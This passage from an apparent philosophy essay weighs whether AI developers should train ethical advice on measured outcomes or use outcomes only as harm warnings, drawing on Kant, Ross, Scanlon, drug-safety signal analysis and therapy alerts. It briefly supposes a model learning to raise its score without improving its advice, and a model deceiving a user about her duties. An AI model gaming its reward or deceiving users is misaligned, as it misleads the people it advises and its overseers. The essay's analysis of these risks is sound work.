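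Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, treats moral progress as solving problems that people face together. *Vindicating universalism* (Blunden and Lane, 2024) explains that he rejects the idea that there are moral truths only an elite can discover, and wants inquiry to give equal weight to everyone affected. He also uses experiments in living to test claims about what groups of people can do. If a model advised junior nurses to leave reporting to senior staff because juniors lack judgement, Kitcher would want juniors to have had a real chance to report before anyone accepted that claim.

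Slavery is a relatively easy case for this method because the refusals were numerous and one-sided. In the nurse's case, the patient who missed her pain relief and the colleague who lost her registration may both complain. Somebody would have to decide which complaints were reasonable, as Dewey required, because a developer couldn't settle the matter by counting them.

### Whether the test is circular

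A person can only reassess a principle by using values she already has. Two nurses who know the same facts may judge their past silence differently, one with approval because she cares most about loyalty and the other with shame because she cares most about honesty. Critics can therefore say that the experiment only reveals the values each nurse brought to it.

Dewey agreed that judgement stops at "the brute act of holding something dear", but he replied that no value has to stay exempt from judgement forever. The nurse may take loyalty for granted while she judges how the report went, and later question loyalty itself because she has seen it harm patients. She can examine each of her values at some point, though not all of them at once.

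That helps one person improve her views, but it does not show that a whole society's views have improved. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that the rejection of slavery was moral learning without assuming that our current beliefs are right. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, answers that we should evaluate the process that produced the change. If people changed their minds because they reduced their biases or learned from experiments in living, we have reason to think the new view is better. Blunden and Lane compare this to medicine, where a double-blind trial gives us more confidence in a drug than a list of patients who got better.

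They argue, however, that the process has a moral assumption built into it. Anderson writes that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity", and Kitcher wants everyone affected to have an equal say. Both requirements presuppose that all human beings have equal moral standing, a fairly recent belief that people still dispute. Blunden and Lane try to support this belief in another way, arguing that it helps large groups of strangers cooperate, especially when people hold it for its own sake. They say this gives us confidence in the belief without proving it.

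This seems a fair criticism, but how much it matters depends on the question. Hospitals already accept that patients and nurses have equal standing, so a developer can assume it when advising the nurse. If someone asks a model whether it is wrong to eat meat, using the same method would mean consulting every person affected but none of the animals. That choice would settle much of the question before any results came in.

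### Adaptation and single trials

People also adapt to bad conditions. A nurse who has spent ten years on a ward where everyone keeps quiet may sincerely say that silence works well. Slaveholders made a more extreme claim of this kind, that the people they enslaved were content and better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson answers that enslaved people continually escaped to the North, while free workers did not go south to ask to be enslaved. Movement in one direction is better evidence than a statement of contentment from someone who cannot leave. A developer could likewise check whether nurses who have worked on both open and secretive wards tend to prefer one kind. This check would still miss people who have adapted so thoroughly that they never consider leaving.

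Mill's life is also weak evidence because it was a single trial with no control. His depression might have come from overwork or from his relationship with his father, and it might have lifted without Marmontel. A defender of Anderson can reply that the case rests on more than timing, since Mill's new account explained things that Bentham's could not. Still, people can find convincing explanations for recoveries that would have happened anyway. His experience is a good reason to suspect a flaw in Bentham's account, but other lives would have to confirm it. Schliesser describes how the philosopher Ryan Muldoon extends Mill's idea to groups that try out new ways of living together over long periods and can test ideas of the right as well as the good. Statistical controls could help separate the effects of advice from other influences in such groups, though averages would leave out the reasons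 people give for their reassessments.

Larger experiments have problems too. The industrialist Robert Owen ran the Scottish factory village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century and presented it as an experiment in social principles. He called these principles "universal, and applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances", but, as Schliesser notes, he did not share his protocols or data. He also had the villagers taught his principles from an early age, so their approval was weak evidence that the principles were sound. An AI company would have similarly weak evidence if nurses had spent years getting advice from its model on what loyalty and honesty require, and the company then asked them whether the advice had been right. It would learn more if nurses who had never used the model also assessed the same cases.

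## The view that duties and rights do not depend on measured welfare

Non-consequentialists hold that duties, rights or other considerations can make an act right or wrong apart from the value of its consequences. Suppose the company interviews nurses who have never used its model, and most say that wards are happier when colleagues keep each other's secrets. Non-consequentialists would doubt that this shows a nurse may ignore a falsified record.

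Few non-consequentialists ignore results altogether, however, so a developer who takes their view seriously has to work out which parts of a piece of advice depend on results. Immanuel Kant, W. D. Ross and T. M. Scanlon would disagree about which parts those are.

### Kant and rules that everyone could follow

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, argues that moral laws cannot rest on experience, because they must hold for every rational being in every circumstance. His test asks a person to state her maxim, the principle she is acting on, and to consider whether she could will that everyone act on it. His example is someone in difficulties who makes a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe promises and making one would be pointless, so the maxim fails the test.

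The colleague's false entry fails the test in the same way. It can hide a missed dose only because people trust drug records, and nobody would trust them if every nurse falsified them when it suited her. The test is less decisive about the nurse who found the entry. If her maxim is "I will ignore false records to save myself trouble", she could hardly want other nurses to follow it when she is a patient. If it is "I will ask a colleague to explain before I report her", she could easily want them to follow it. The answer depends heavily on how she describes her action, which is a well-known weakness of the test. But she can apply the test without knowing how satisfied she will be in three months.

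Kant distinguishes between asking whether a false promise is prudent and asking whether it is consistent with duty. Only the first question depends on consequences, such as losing people's trust. He also describes a merchant who charges a child the same price as anyone else because fair dealing is good for business. A survey of whether honest merchants earn more could help a merchant judge what is prudent, but cheating children would be wrong whatever the result. Similarly, if nurses who report are less satisfied afterwards, that is relevant to whether reporting is prudent for our nurse but not, on Kant's view, to whether it is her duty.

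Kant does give wellbeing some moral importance. He says people have at least an indirect duty to secure their own happiness, because someone who is discontented and under pressure is more easily tempted to neglect her other duties. A fall in the nurse's life satisfaction from 7 to 4 would therefore be a good reason to help her, but not evidence that she did wrong. Kant also holds that whether welfare is good depends on the character of the person who has it. If the colleague steals painkillers for years and rates her life at 9, he would not count that as a good result.

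### Ross and the weighing of duties

The British philosopher Ross thought Kant's exceptionless duties were too rigid and consequentialism too simple. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he instead proposes a list of prima facie duties, which he did not claim was complete. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make the act a person's actual duty if no other morally important feature counted against it. The examples in the last column apply the list to the nurse.

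| Prima facie duty | What it rests on | How it might apply to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, explicit or implied | She accepted the Code when she registered |
| Reparation | An earlier wrong of one's own | She countersigned the entry without checking it |
| Gratitude | What others have done for one | The colleague once helped her through a bad year |
| Justice | Happiness distributed out of line with merit | A blameless junior nurse may get the blame |
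| Beneficence | The chance to improve other people's condition | Patients could get their pain relief |
| Self-improvement | The chance to improve one's own character or mind | She could learn to speak up |
| Non-maleficence | The chance of injuring others | A mistaken report could ruin the colleague |

Ross offers no formula for combining these duties. The nurse has to study her situation until she forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is most pressing.

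Ross's main argument against consequentialism concerns promises. Suppose the nurse has promised to speak to the colleague before telling anyone else. Keeping the promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the colleague, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. If everything else is equal, a consequentialist has to say she should break it. Ross thinks that almost nobody believes this, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking a promise.

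Consequentialists reply that everything else is never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises and breaking one weakens it. Call these effects $x$ and $y$. Keeping the promise is then worth $1{,}000+x$ and breaking it $1{,}001-y$, so keeping it may well come out ahead. Ross answers that we can always imagine a larger benefit from breaking it. If the immediate benefit is $1{,}000+x+y+z$, the totals are

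$$\text{keep: } 1{,}000+x \qquad\qquad \text{break: } (1{,}000+x+y+z)-y = 1{,}000+x+z$$

Breaking the promise now produces $z$ more good than keeping it, so a consequentialist has to recommend breaking it, however small $z$ is. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not affect anyone else's trust, but Ross thinks the promise is still binding.

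Under this argument, promises have weight but are not absolute. If the colleague were about to use a syringe she had tampered with, Ross would expect the nurse to break her promise at once.

### Scanlon and reasonable rejection

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases right and wrong on what people can justify to one another. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burdens it would place on her with the burdens the alternatives would place on others.

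A patient could reasonably reject a principle that let nurses keep quiet about false drug records whenever reporting would be unpleasant, since she might go without pain relief or catch hepatitis C so that a nurse could avoid a month of awkwardness. But a nurse could also reasonably reject a principle that required her to report however much it harmed her, while the hospital did nothing to protect her. A principle that neither could reasonably reject is probably somewhere in between, such as a duty to report through a channel that gives the nurse reasonable protection.

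### Why a fall in wellbeing can be no evidence at all

The non-consequentialist's case against correcting duties with welfare data can be written as a calculation. Let $M$ be a moral claim and $D$ some data. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(\text{not }M\mid D)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid \text{not }M)}$$

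The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the data are if the claim is true with how probable they are if it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the data should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

Suppose a developer is 80% confident that nurses have a duty to report falsified records whatever this does to their own wellbeing, and then sees the nurse's score fall from 7 to 4 after she reports. Perhaps 40% of nurses who report at hospitals like hers suffer a fall of this size, because managers there treat them badly. Managers would treat them just as badly if the duty did not exist, so the probability of the fall is 40% either way. The developer should therefore still be 80% confident in the duty. Ten thousand more such scores would make no difference, because each would be equally likely whether or not the duty existed.

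The calculation is correct, but it cannot refute a consequentialist because it assumes that the duty does not depend on welfare. Suppose a developer is 60% confident in a duty-based theory on which the nurse should certainly report, and 40% confident in consequentialism. If consequentialism is true, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that reporting is right. The overall probability that she should report is $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$. If good data on everyone affected then lowered that 50% to 20%, the overall probability would fall to $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.2=0.68$. The 60:40 split between the theories would stay the same, because neither theory predicts how managers treat nurses.

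Ross regards the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. He thinks people should reject a conviction only if it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. He argues that observation could never conclusively show whether right acts always produce the most good, because researchers would have to trace each act's consequences indefinitely, for people affected indirectly as well as directly. Even if right acts did always produce the most good, he says, this would be "interesting but not morally important".

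The history of abolition makes Ross's confidence in reflection look excessive. Condorcet was thoughtful and well educated enough to meet Ross's standard, yet according to Anderson it took protests and testimony to correct views like his. This is a serious objection to relying on the convictions of what Ross calls "the best people". But it gives little support to using wellbeing scores, because the protests and testimony were claims about what people were owed, which a drop in a score from 7 to 4 is not.

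Guilt is a more difficult case because it can be evidence about whether the nurse was right to report. If people's consciences are at all reliable, she is more likely to feel guilty if reporting was wrong than if it was right. But her guilt is evidence because it reflects a moral judgement, not because it is unpleasant. A life-satisfaction score mixes any guilt with the effects of night shifts, unfriendly colleagues and everything else in her life.

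### Separating the moral premise from the factual one

Most advice based on duty also relies on facts. The model's case for reporting might be:

1. Nurses ought to protect patients from serious harm when they can do so at a reasonable cost.
2. Reporting a falsified drug record protects patients from serious harm, at a reasonable cost to the nurse.
3. So the nurse ought to report the record.

The first premise is moral and the second is mostly factual. Kant and Ross both leave room for this division. Kant says that people need judgement "sharpened through experience" to recognize the cases to which a moral law applies. Ross considers some convictions certain, such as that promises create claims. He separates these from fallible opinions that rest on an imperfect study of whether certain institutions and types of action do good or harm. Data could clearly correct those opinions.

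Take the part of premise 2 that says reporting protects patients. Suppose the developer starts out 50% confident in it and then learns that complaints of untreated pain fell in the three months after nurses reported. If such a fall has a probability of 0.7 when reporting protects patients and 0.2 when it does not, then

$$P(\text{protects}\mid D)=\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.2}=\frac{0.35}{0.45}\approx0.78$$

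If complaints had not fallen, the same figures would have reduced the developer's confidence to about 0.27.

The effect on the whole argument also depends on the moral premise. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in premise 1, considers the burden on the nurse reasonable, and treats the two premises as independent. The probability that both hold rises from $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ to about $0.9\times0.78=0.70$. This increase comes entirely from the factual premise, and more welfare data could not raise the probability above 0.9, because the remaining doubt is about whether nurses have the duty at all.

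If the data showed the opposite, nurses would still have a duty to protect patients, but they might need to fulfill it differently, such as by going to the hospital pharmacist instead of the ward manager. Data could also correct the model's advice to nurses about the risk of retaliation and how quickly they need to act.

Some duties do not depend on premise 2. If the nurse owes patients honest records whether or not a false entry would harm them, the relevant fact is whether the record is false. An inquiry might later find that the dispensing machine was broken and the colleague had written down what she honestly believed. That finding would change what the nurse should have done, even though nobody measured anyone's welfare.

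The division is not always this clear. "At a reasonable cost" in premise 2 mixes a fact about how much of a burden reporting places on nurses with a judgement about how much they can be expected to bear. A survey can supply only the fact. The Code's "appropriate action" also mixes fact and judgement.

A training score makes the problem worse because it applies to a whole answer. Suppose the model tells nurses, "You should report this, and your manager will protect you." Nurses who follow the advice fare badly because their managers do not protect them. If the developer trains on their scores, the model might learn to stop recommending reports instead of learning to stop making false promises about managers. To fix the right part, someone has to read the advice and correct the false claim.

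### Where duties themselves depend on outcomes

Even for a non-consequentialist, some moral claims have a likelihood ratio other than 1. Ross's duty of beneficence requires people to improve the lives of others, so the nurse needs to know what helps them. Ross adds that people with no special obligations should do whatever produces the most good, and that the general good is still one of the main factors in what is right when they do have such obligations.

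He treats non-maleficence as a separate and stricter duty. He says that we would not normally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. The data would therefore have to record who caused each harm and its size. A patient's loss of two points of wellbeing counts for more in judging the nurse if the nurse gave her the wrong drug than if the nurse failed to prevent someone else's theft.

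Ross lets results count for more than many non-consequentialists do. He thinks the right act is the one a person would see to be her duty if she knew everything, and that almost any act will eventually help or harm people in ways she can't foresee. Suppose the colleague turns out to be innocent, loses her job during the inquiry and becomes seriously ill. Ross could say that reporting her was wrong but that the nurse was not to blame. Outcome data can therefore count against the verdict that the nurse should have reported her, but not against the principle that promises, or risks to patients, create duties.

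Applying Scanlon's theory requires knowing roughly how much a principle would burden nurses and how much it would burden patients, because the theory compares those burdens. The comparison concerns what people in a given position can generally expect, so one nurse's score of 4 matters little, but a survey of nurses who have reported could matter a great deal. If the survey showed that half of them lost their careers, nurses would have a much stronger objection to a strict duty to report.

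The survey would have to present the results in the right form, though, because Scanlon does not allow small benefits to many people to add up and outweigh a severe burden on one. In his example, Jones, a technician, is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for a very large audience. Scanlon holds that we should rescue him however many people are watching.

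Suppose that hushing up thefts makes each of 200 hospital staff 0.1 points happier and one patient 8 points less happy. The staff gain 20 points in total, more than the patient loses, so a developer who used totals or averages would favour hushing up the thefts. Scanlon would compare each staff member's 0.1 with the patient's 8 and side with the patient. Both methods use the same measurements, but Scanlon's needs the individual figures, which can't be recovered from a total or average.

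Virtue ethics can give outcomes another role, as evidence about which character traits are virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes theories about which choices morality requires from theories about what kind of person one should be, and virtue ethics is traditionally of the second kind. Many of its defenders follow Aristotle in connecting virtue with flourishing, or living well as a human being. Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), describes virtues as character traits people need to flourish. If honest people generally lived much worse lives than dishonest people, we would have reason to doubt that honesty is a virtue in this sense.

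Hursthouse compares the claim that virtue benefits people to a doctor's advice about healthy living. Someone who doesn't smoke may still die young, but this doesn't show that the advice not to smoke was bad. Similarly, a nurse may suffer for her honesty even though honesty is generally good for people. Aristotle thought that acting well was part of flourishing, so a satisfaction score three months after a difficult decision would measure only a small part of flourishing. A better test of whether virtue benefits people would follow many people through much of their lives, but researchers would still have to decide whose lives had gone well.

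### Rewriting duties as outcomes

A consequentialist may reply that the contrast between duties and results is a mistake. If broken promises matter, a developer can count them as bad results. Philosophers call this move consequentializing. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, does it by taking whatever features of an act are relevant in a moral theory and building them into the act's consequences. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory. The consequentialist version ranks outcomes so that the act with the best available outcome is always one that the original theory permits.

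The recipe depends on a broad sense of "outcome". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers who use the recipe now take an act's outcome to be everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself. Breaking a promise then has a bad outcome even if nobody suffers for it.

Consequentializing could be convenient for an AI company, because training requires a numerical score and this seems to be a way of turning duties into one. A developer could count uncorrected records, broken promises and lies, give each a penalty and subtract the total from the welfare score. The philosopher Seth Lazar has a similar practical motive, according to the encyclopedia. He consequentializes his own duty-based theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when people are uncertain of the facts.

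The penalties would have to come from the moral theory. The most general version of the method ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives, so a developer has to know which acts are permissible before building the ranking. The developer could use the score to measure how often users of the model break promises, but not to show that the theory is wrong about promises, because the score is based on the theory.

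Setting the penalties is also difficult. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which can be restated roughly as the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If every answer the model could give has some tiny chance of containing a lie, then every answer has an expected value of minus infinity, and the developer can't rank them. For absolute bans, Dreier suggests giving avoidance of the forbidden act priority over everything else, so that other considerations matter only when two options are equal in that respect. This avoids the infinities, but a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of a lie would then outweigh a patient's life.

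### Why the developer cannot simply count broken promises

Suppose Abe can either keep his promise or break it and so prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Most people think Abe should keep his promise, even though more promises would then be broken. The encyclopedia uses this case to show that counting broken promises as bad results isn't enough to account for this judgment, since someone who wanted as few broken promises as possible would tell Abe to break his. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point about rights. He distinguished a "utilitarianism of rights", which tries to minimize the total number of violations, from the view that rights are constraints on what each person may do.

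Duties of this kind are agent-relative, which means they give different people different aims. Abe's aim is that Abe keeps his promises, and Bert's is that Bert keeps his. To reproduce this, a consequentialist has to let the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person, so that the outcome Abe should bring about can be one that a bystander would rank lower. The ranking may also have to vary with the time of action. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consequentialism*, a review of an anthology on the subject, notes that people are not supposed to kill someone now even to prevent themselves from killing more people later.

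A developer could imitate some of this by scoring each conversation only on what that user went on to do. The score for the nurse's conversation would depend on whether she kept her promise, and it would not improve if breaking it led two other nurses to keep theirs. Similarly, if the model exaggerated the nurse's legal duty and she corrected the record as a result, the deception could still count against the model. These scores could help check whether advice respects duties that someone has already accepted, but they would not measure how well things went overall, which is what attracted consequentialists to outcome data.

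Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist the recipe altogether. He tries to make things as easy as possible for consequentializers, and asks only whether a single ranking of possible worlds from best to worst could reproduce a theory's verdicts about which acts are right. He finds three kinds of theory for which it could not:

- Theories with agent-relative duties. Abe and Bert should rank the same two worlds differently, so no single ranking suits both. One can say that they share the aim of keeping their promises, as two runners share the aim of winning, but different facts would fulfil the aim for each of them. Brown concludes that such theories are better understood as giving each person something different to maximize.
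- Theories with moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids both breaking a promise of secrecy and leaving patients at risk, and the nurse can't avoid doing one of them. A complete ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one at the top, so it would approve something that the theory forbids.
- Theories on which an act's rightness depends on the other options in a way that no ranking allows. Brown imagines a rule that permits any act producing at least 80% of the wellbeing that the best option would produce. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the one that produces 80 is wrong. If we replace 120 with 60, it becomes permissible, although the option that produces 100 was available both times.

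Defenders of consequentializing dispute each of these limits. They usually accept person-relative rankings, and some deny that a plausible theory could contain real dilemmas. Brown notes that "consequentialism" is a technical term with no single correct definition, so the disagreement is partly about what to call a theory with a separate ranking for each person.

On Brown's account, a consequentializer has to use "the good" as a technical term for whatever people ought to maximize, which need not be anyone's welfare. Suppose a nurse falsifies a record, the patient suffers no harm and nobody ever finds out. The patient's life satisfaction is the same as it would be with an honest record, but the consequentialized score is lower. The developer would have to audit the records to detect the difference, because asking the patient how they feel could not reveal it.

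Philosophers also disagree about whether the badness of breaking a promise explains its wrongness, or the reverse. Ross argued in later work that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break them. Consequentializers who believe their new theories, rather than using them only for convenience, say that the badness explains the wrongness. In their view, Abe should keep his promise because he has a special responsibility for what he does, and so ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Both sides can agree on every verdict about Abe, so measuring what happens to him and his friends will not settle which side is right.

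## The view that results should warn of harm but not train the model

On the fourth view of outcome data, a company should use results to find out where its model may be doing harm, and people should then read the conversations and decide what, if anything, was wrong with the advice. They may rewrite the model's guidelines or its training examples, but no questionnaire or harm report becomes part of the reward. This view relies on people being able to agree that something bad has happened even when they disagree about moral theory. For example, philosophers who disagree about why Abe should keep his promise can still agree that it is bad when a colleague attacks a nurse for reporting him.

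Suppose 11 nurses tell the company in one month that they took its model's advice to report a colleague and that their managers punished them for it. If these complaints lowered the model's reward, it would learn to recommend reporting less often, whatever had gone wrong. An investigator who reads the 11 conversations may find that the model told every nurse to raise the matter at a staff meeting, in front of the colleague. Or she may find that nine of the nurses work for the same hospital group, which would be a reason to contact a regulator rather than change the model.

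One argument for this view is that people agree more readily about severe harms than about benefits. The two simulators that disagreed about telling patients of their missed doses would both score a fatal overdose as a disaster, and Ross and Scanlon would also consider it one. But people will disagree about whether the colleague losing her registration is a harm or a fair result, so a company would have to keep its list of harms short.

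A warning also requires less information than a reward. To train a model on outcomes, a developer needs to know which of two answers is better, even when both are decent, but a warning only requires knowing that some results are bad enough to investigate. Mistaken warnings usually do less harm, too. A false alarm wastes an investigator's time, whereas a mistaken reward can affect every later conversation on the subject, and the model may learn to improve its score without improving its advice.

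### How drug regulators use harm reports

Drug regulators already work this way. Clinical trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers after a drug goes on sale. The FDA, the US drug regulator, does not require proof that the drug caused a reported event. It also warns that it does not receive reports of every event, and that nobody can use its database to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

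A reporting database contains neither the number of people who took a drug nor the number who had a reaction and told no one. Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports. Suppose an AI company opens a form for users who came to harm after following its model's advice, and 2,100 people fill it in during the first year. Some of them had followed advice to end a relationship, and some describe threats from a partner or former partner. The figures here are invented:

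| Advice the user followed | Reports of threats | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| End the relationship | a = 12 | b = 88 |
| Anything else | c = 60 | d = 1,940 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{12/88}{60/1{,}940}\approx4.4$$

The odds that a report concerns threats are thus about 4.4 times as high for advice to leave as for other advice. Small numbers make such a ratio unstable, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

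$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR}\pm1.96\sqrt{\tfrac1a+\tfrac1b+\tfrac1c+\tfrac1d}\right)\approx 2.3\text{ to }8.5$$

By a common convention, analysts flag a combination if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports of it, or five on a stricter version. This example meets both versions. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) insist in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that analysts call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and never a risk.

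In the invented example, the ratio would be 4.4 whether 2,000 or two million people had followed the advice. But 6 in every 1,000 would have reported threats in the first case, and 6 in every million in the second.

The ratio can also change when users are in no more or less danger than before. If users stop bothering to report loneliness after a break-up, and b falls from 88 to 28, the ratio rises to 13.9. If a news story about a stalker doubles the reports of threats from 12 to 24, it rises to 8.8. If a scandal over some other kind of advice raises c from 60 to 300, it falls to 0.9 and the signal disappears, which is known as masking. This is why Cutroneo and colleagues warn against reading a low ratio as evidence that a drug is safe.

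Even a stable ratio does not establish the cause. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so people who take diabetes drugs may report pancreatitis even if the drugs don't cause it. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for a treatment is also a cause of the harm. Similarly, a threatening partner probably makes a model more likely to advise leaving. Users who get this advice could report more threats than other users even if leaving made them safer.

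Regulators therefore treat the ratio as a first screen. Reviewers then check whether the problem is already known, and they read the individual accounts to establish the order of events and look for other explanations. A reviewer of the 12 reports would check whether the threats began before the conversation and whether the model asked about violence before advising anyone to leave. If it did not ask, the company can correct that fault without deciding whether people should generally leave unhappy relationships.

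The method works best for rare events that are often caused by drugs and seldom by anything else. For common events such as heart disease, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend healthcare databases instead. Sadness is common after a break-up whatever advice people received, so a reporting form would be a poor way to find out whether the advice made them sadder.

### A signal that trials did not confirm

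Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, shows that a safety signal can be far from a finding of harm. The FDA began investigating it and similar drugs in July 2023, after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024) searched a worldwide database of about 36 million reports. They found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide and a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 1.45 (interval 1.18 to 1.77), and called for urgent clarification.

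The ratio depended heavily on the analysts' choices. It rose to 3.86 when they compared semaglutide only with metformin, another diabetes drug. When they left out reports that also mentioned antidepressants, it fell to 1.28 and they no longer detected a signal.

Results for the related drug liraglutide varied even more. For completed suicide, Schoretsanitis and colleagues found a ratio of 0.18. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, which used FDA's database, gives 18.1, about 100 times as high. The higher figure comes from very few cases and, according to the paper, measures neither how often suicide occurs nor whether the drug causes it.

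To settle the question, FDA turned to data that included everyone who had taken the drugs. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour (FDA, 2026). It also compared the insurance records of about 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a drug of this class or one of another class, and found no increase in self-harm. It then asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three weight-loss drugs, which had carried it since their approval because of experience with older medicines.

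This case supports the restricted view. If someone had built the early signal into a reward, a model could have learned to steer people away from these drugs, and nobody would have had a particular reason to check it. But the inquiry took two and a half years, and FDA could complete it only because companies had already run 91 placebo-controlled trials. AI companies have no comparable set of trials for advice such as ending a relationship.

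### Alerts in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists have tested a warning system in talk therapy, which is a closer parallel to advice. Clients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire about their symptoms or how they are coping, often at every session. In the more advanced systems, software compares the answers with earlier clients' progress. If a client's symptoms are much worse than that progress would predict, the software alerts the therapist that the client is "not on track". The therapist then decides whether to change the treatment. Some systems also provide tools for finding out what is holding the client back, such as extra questionnaires, manuals and videos.

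Therapists seem to need the alerts. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which researchers asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would get worse. The therapists named 3, and 40 got worse.

The alerts help a little. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 randomized trials with 13,807 participants and found a benefit of 0.14, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.21. This figure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average client whose therapist received feedback did better than about 56% of clients whose therapist did not, where 50% would mean no effect.

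For clients who were not on track, 13 studies found an effect size (d) of 0.29, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.46. An alarm should help this group most, but the extra benefit is uncertain. An earlier meta-analysis of 58 studies, which de Jong and colleagues call the most comprehensive, found effects of only 0.17 for these clients and 0.15 overall. It included studies without random assignment.

Even the small effects may be overestimates, because many trials measured success with the same questionnaire they used for feedback. In trials of one popular system, Rognstad and colleagues found an effect of 0.11 on symptoms and 0.34 on quality of life and functioning, which those trials often measured with the system's own questions. However, many therapists barely used the feedback, so the trials may have made the systems look less useful than they are.

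The person who receives an alert also needs to know how to respond. Two meta-analyses found effects between 0.35 and 0.49 for clients who were not on track when the system included the problem-solving tools. De Jong and colleagues note that some recent studies found no benefit from alerts alone, and that alerts without guidance may be demoralizing. An AI company that collected harm reports without training anyone to investigate them could expect little benefit.

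The comparison between therapy and ethical advice has a more basic limit. Therapist and client usually agree that the client should feel better, so worse symptoms are a reason to reconsider the treatment. But the nurse asked what she ought to do, and doing it may make her feel worse for a while. An alert about her should therefore lead someone to ask whether she has support at work.

### Harm reports about AI systems

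Reports of harm from chatbots are scattered across several kinds of records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to, groups reports by incident and draws heavily on news stories. This makes it useful for finding types of failure, but its contents depend partly on what journalists choose to cover. It has no count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

Consumers can also complain to regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects complaints without verifying each one. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots, which are designed to act like friends or partners. Such an order is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

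In Garcia v. Character Technologies, filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleged that a companion chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage the court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the claims could succeed, so the ruling did not establish the facts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

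Such lawsuits can help someone investigating advice because they can reveal long stretches of the conversation, which serve much the same purpose as a doctor's account in a drug report. However, a complaint quotes the passages that help the people suing, and an investigator would need the rest of the conversation. These cases also concern people in acute distress rather than people weighing a duty, so they are only indirect evidence about ethical advice.

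Incident records and lawsuits describe what happened to people, but they don't show how many people use the system, which developers know. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate describes people's state during the conversation, not what happened after they acted on an answer, and many of them may have been in distress before the conversation began. To estimate a risk, someone would have to follow up a sample of users.

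### Harms that nobody reports

Critics of the restricted view can point out that most harm never reaches a reporting system, even in medicine. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. If doctors rarely report something so dramatic, few users will report that they followed a chatbot's advice and gradually lost their friends.

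A developer also can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the reports by a fixed number. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the extent of under-reporting is unknown and may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions. Harms to third parties are even harder to detect. If the model persuades the nurse to keep quiet, a patient who lies awake in pain won't know that a chatbot was involved.

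A defender can reply that a company could contact a random sample of users some months after they asked for advice, and also accept reports from people who have never used the model. Contacting users would find some harms to them that would otherwise go unreported. Neither measure would help the patient much, because the patient would still not know what to report.

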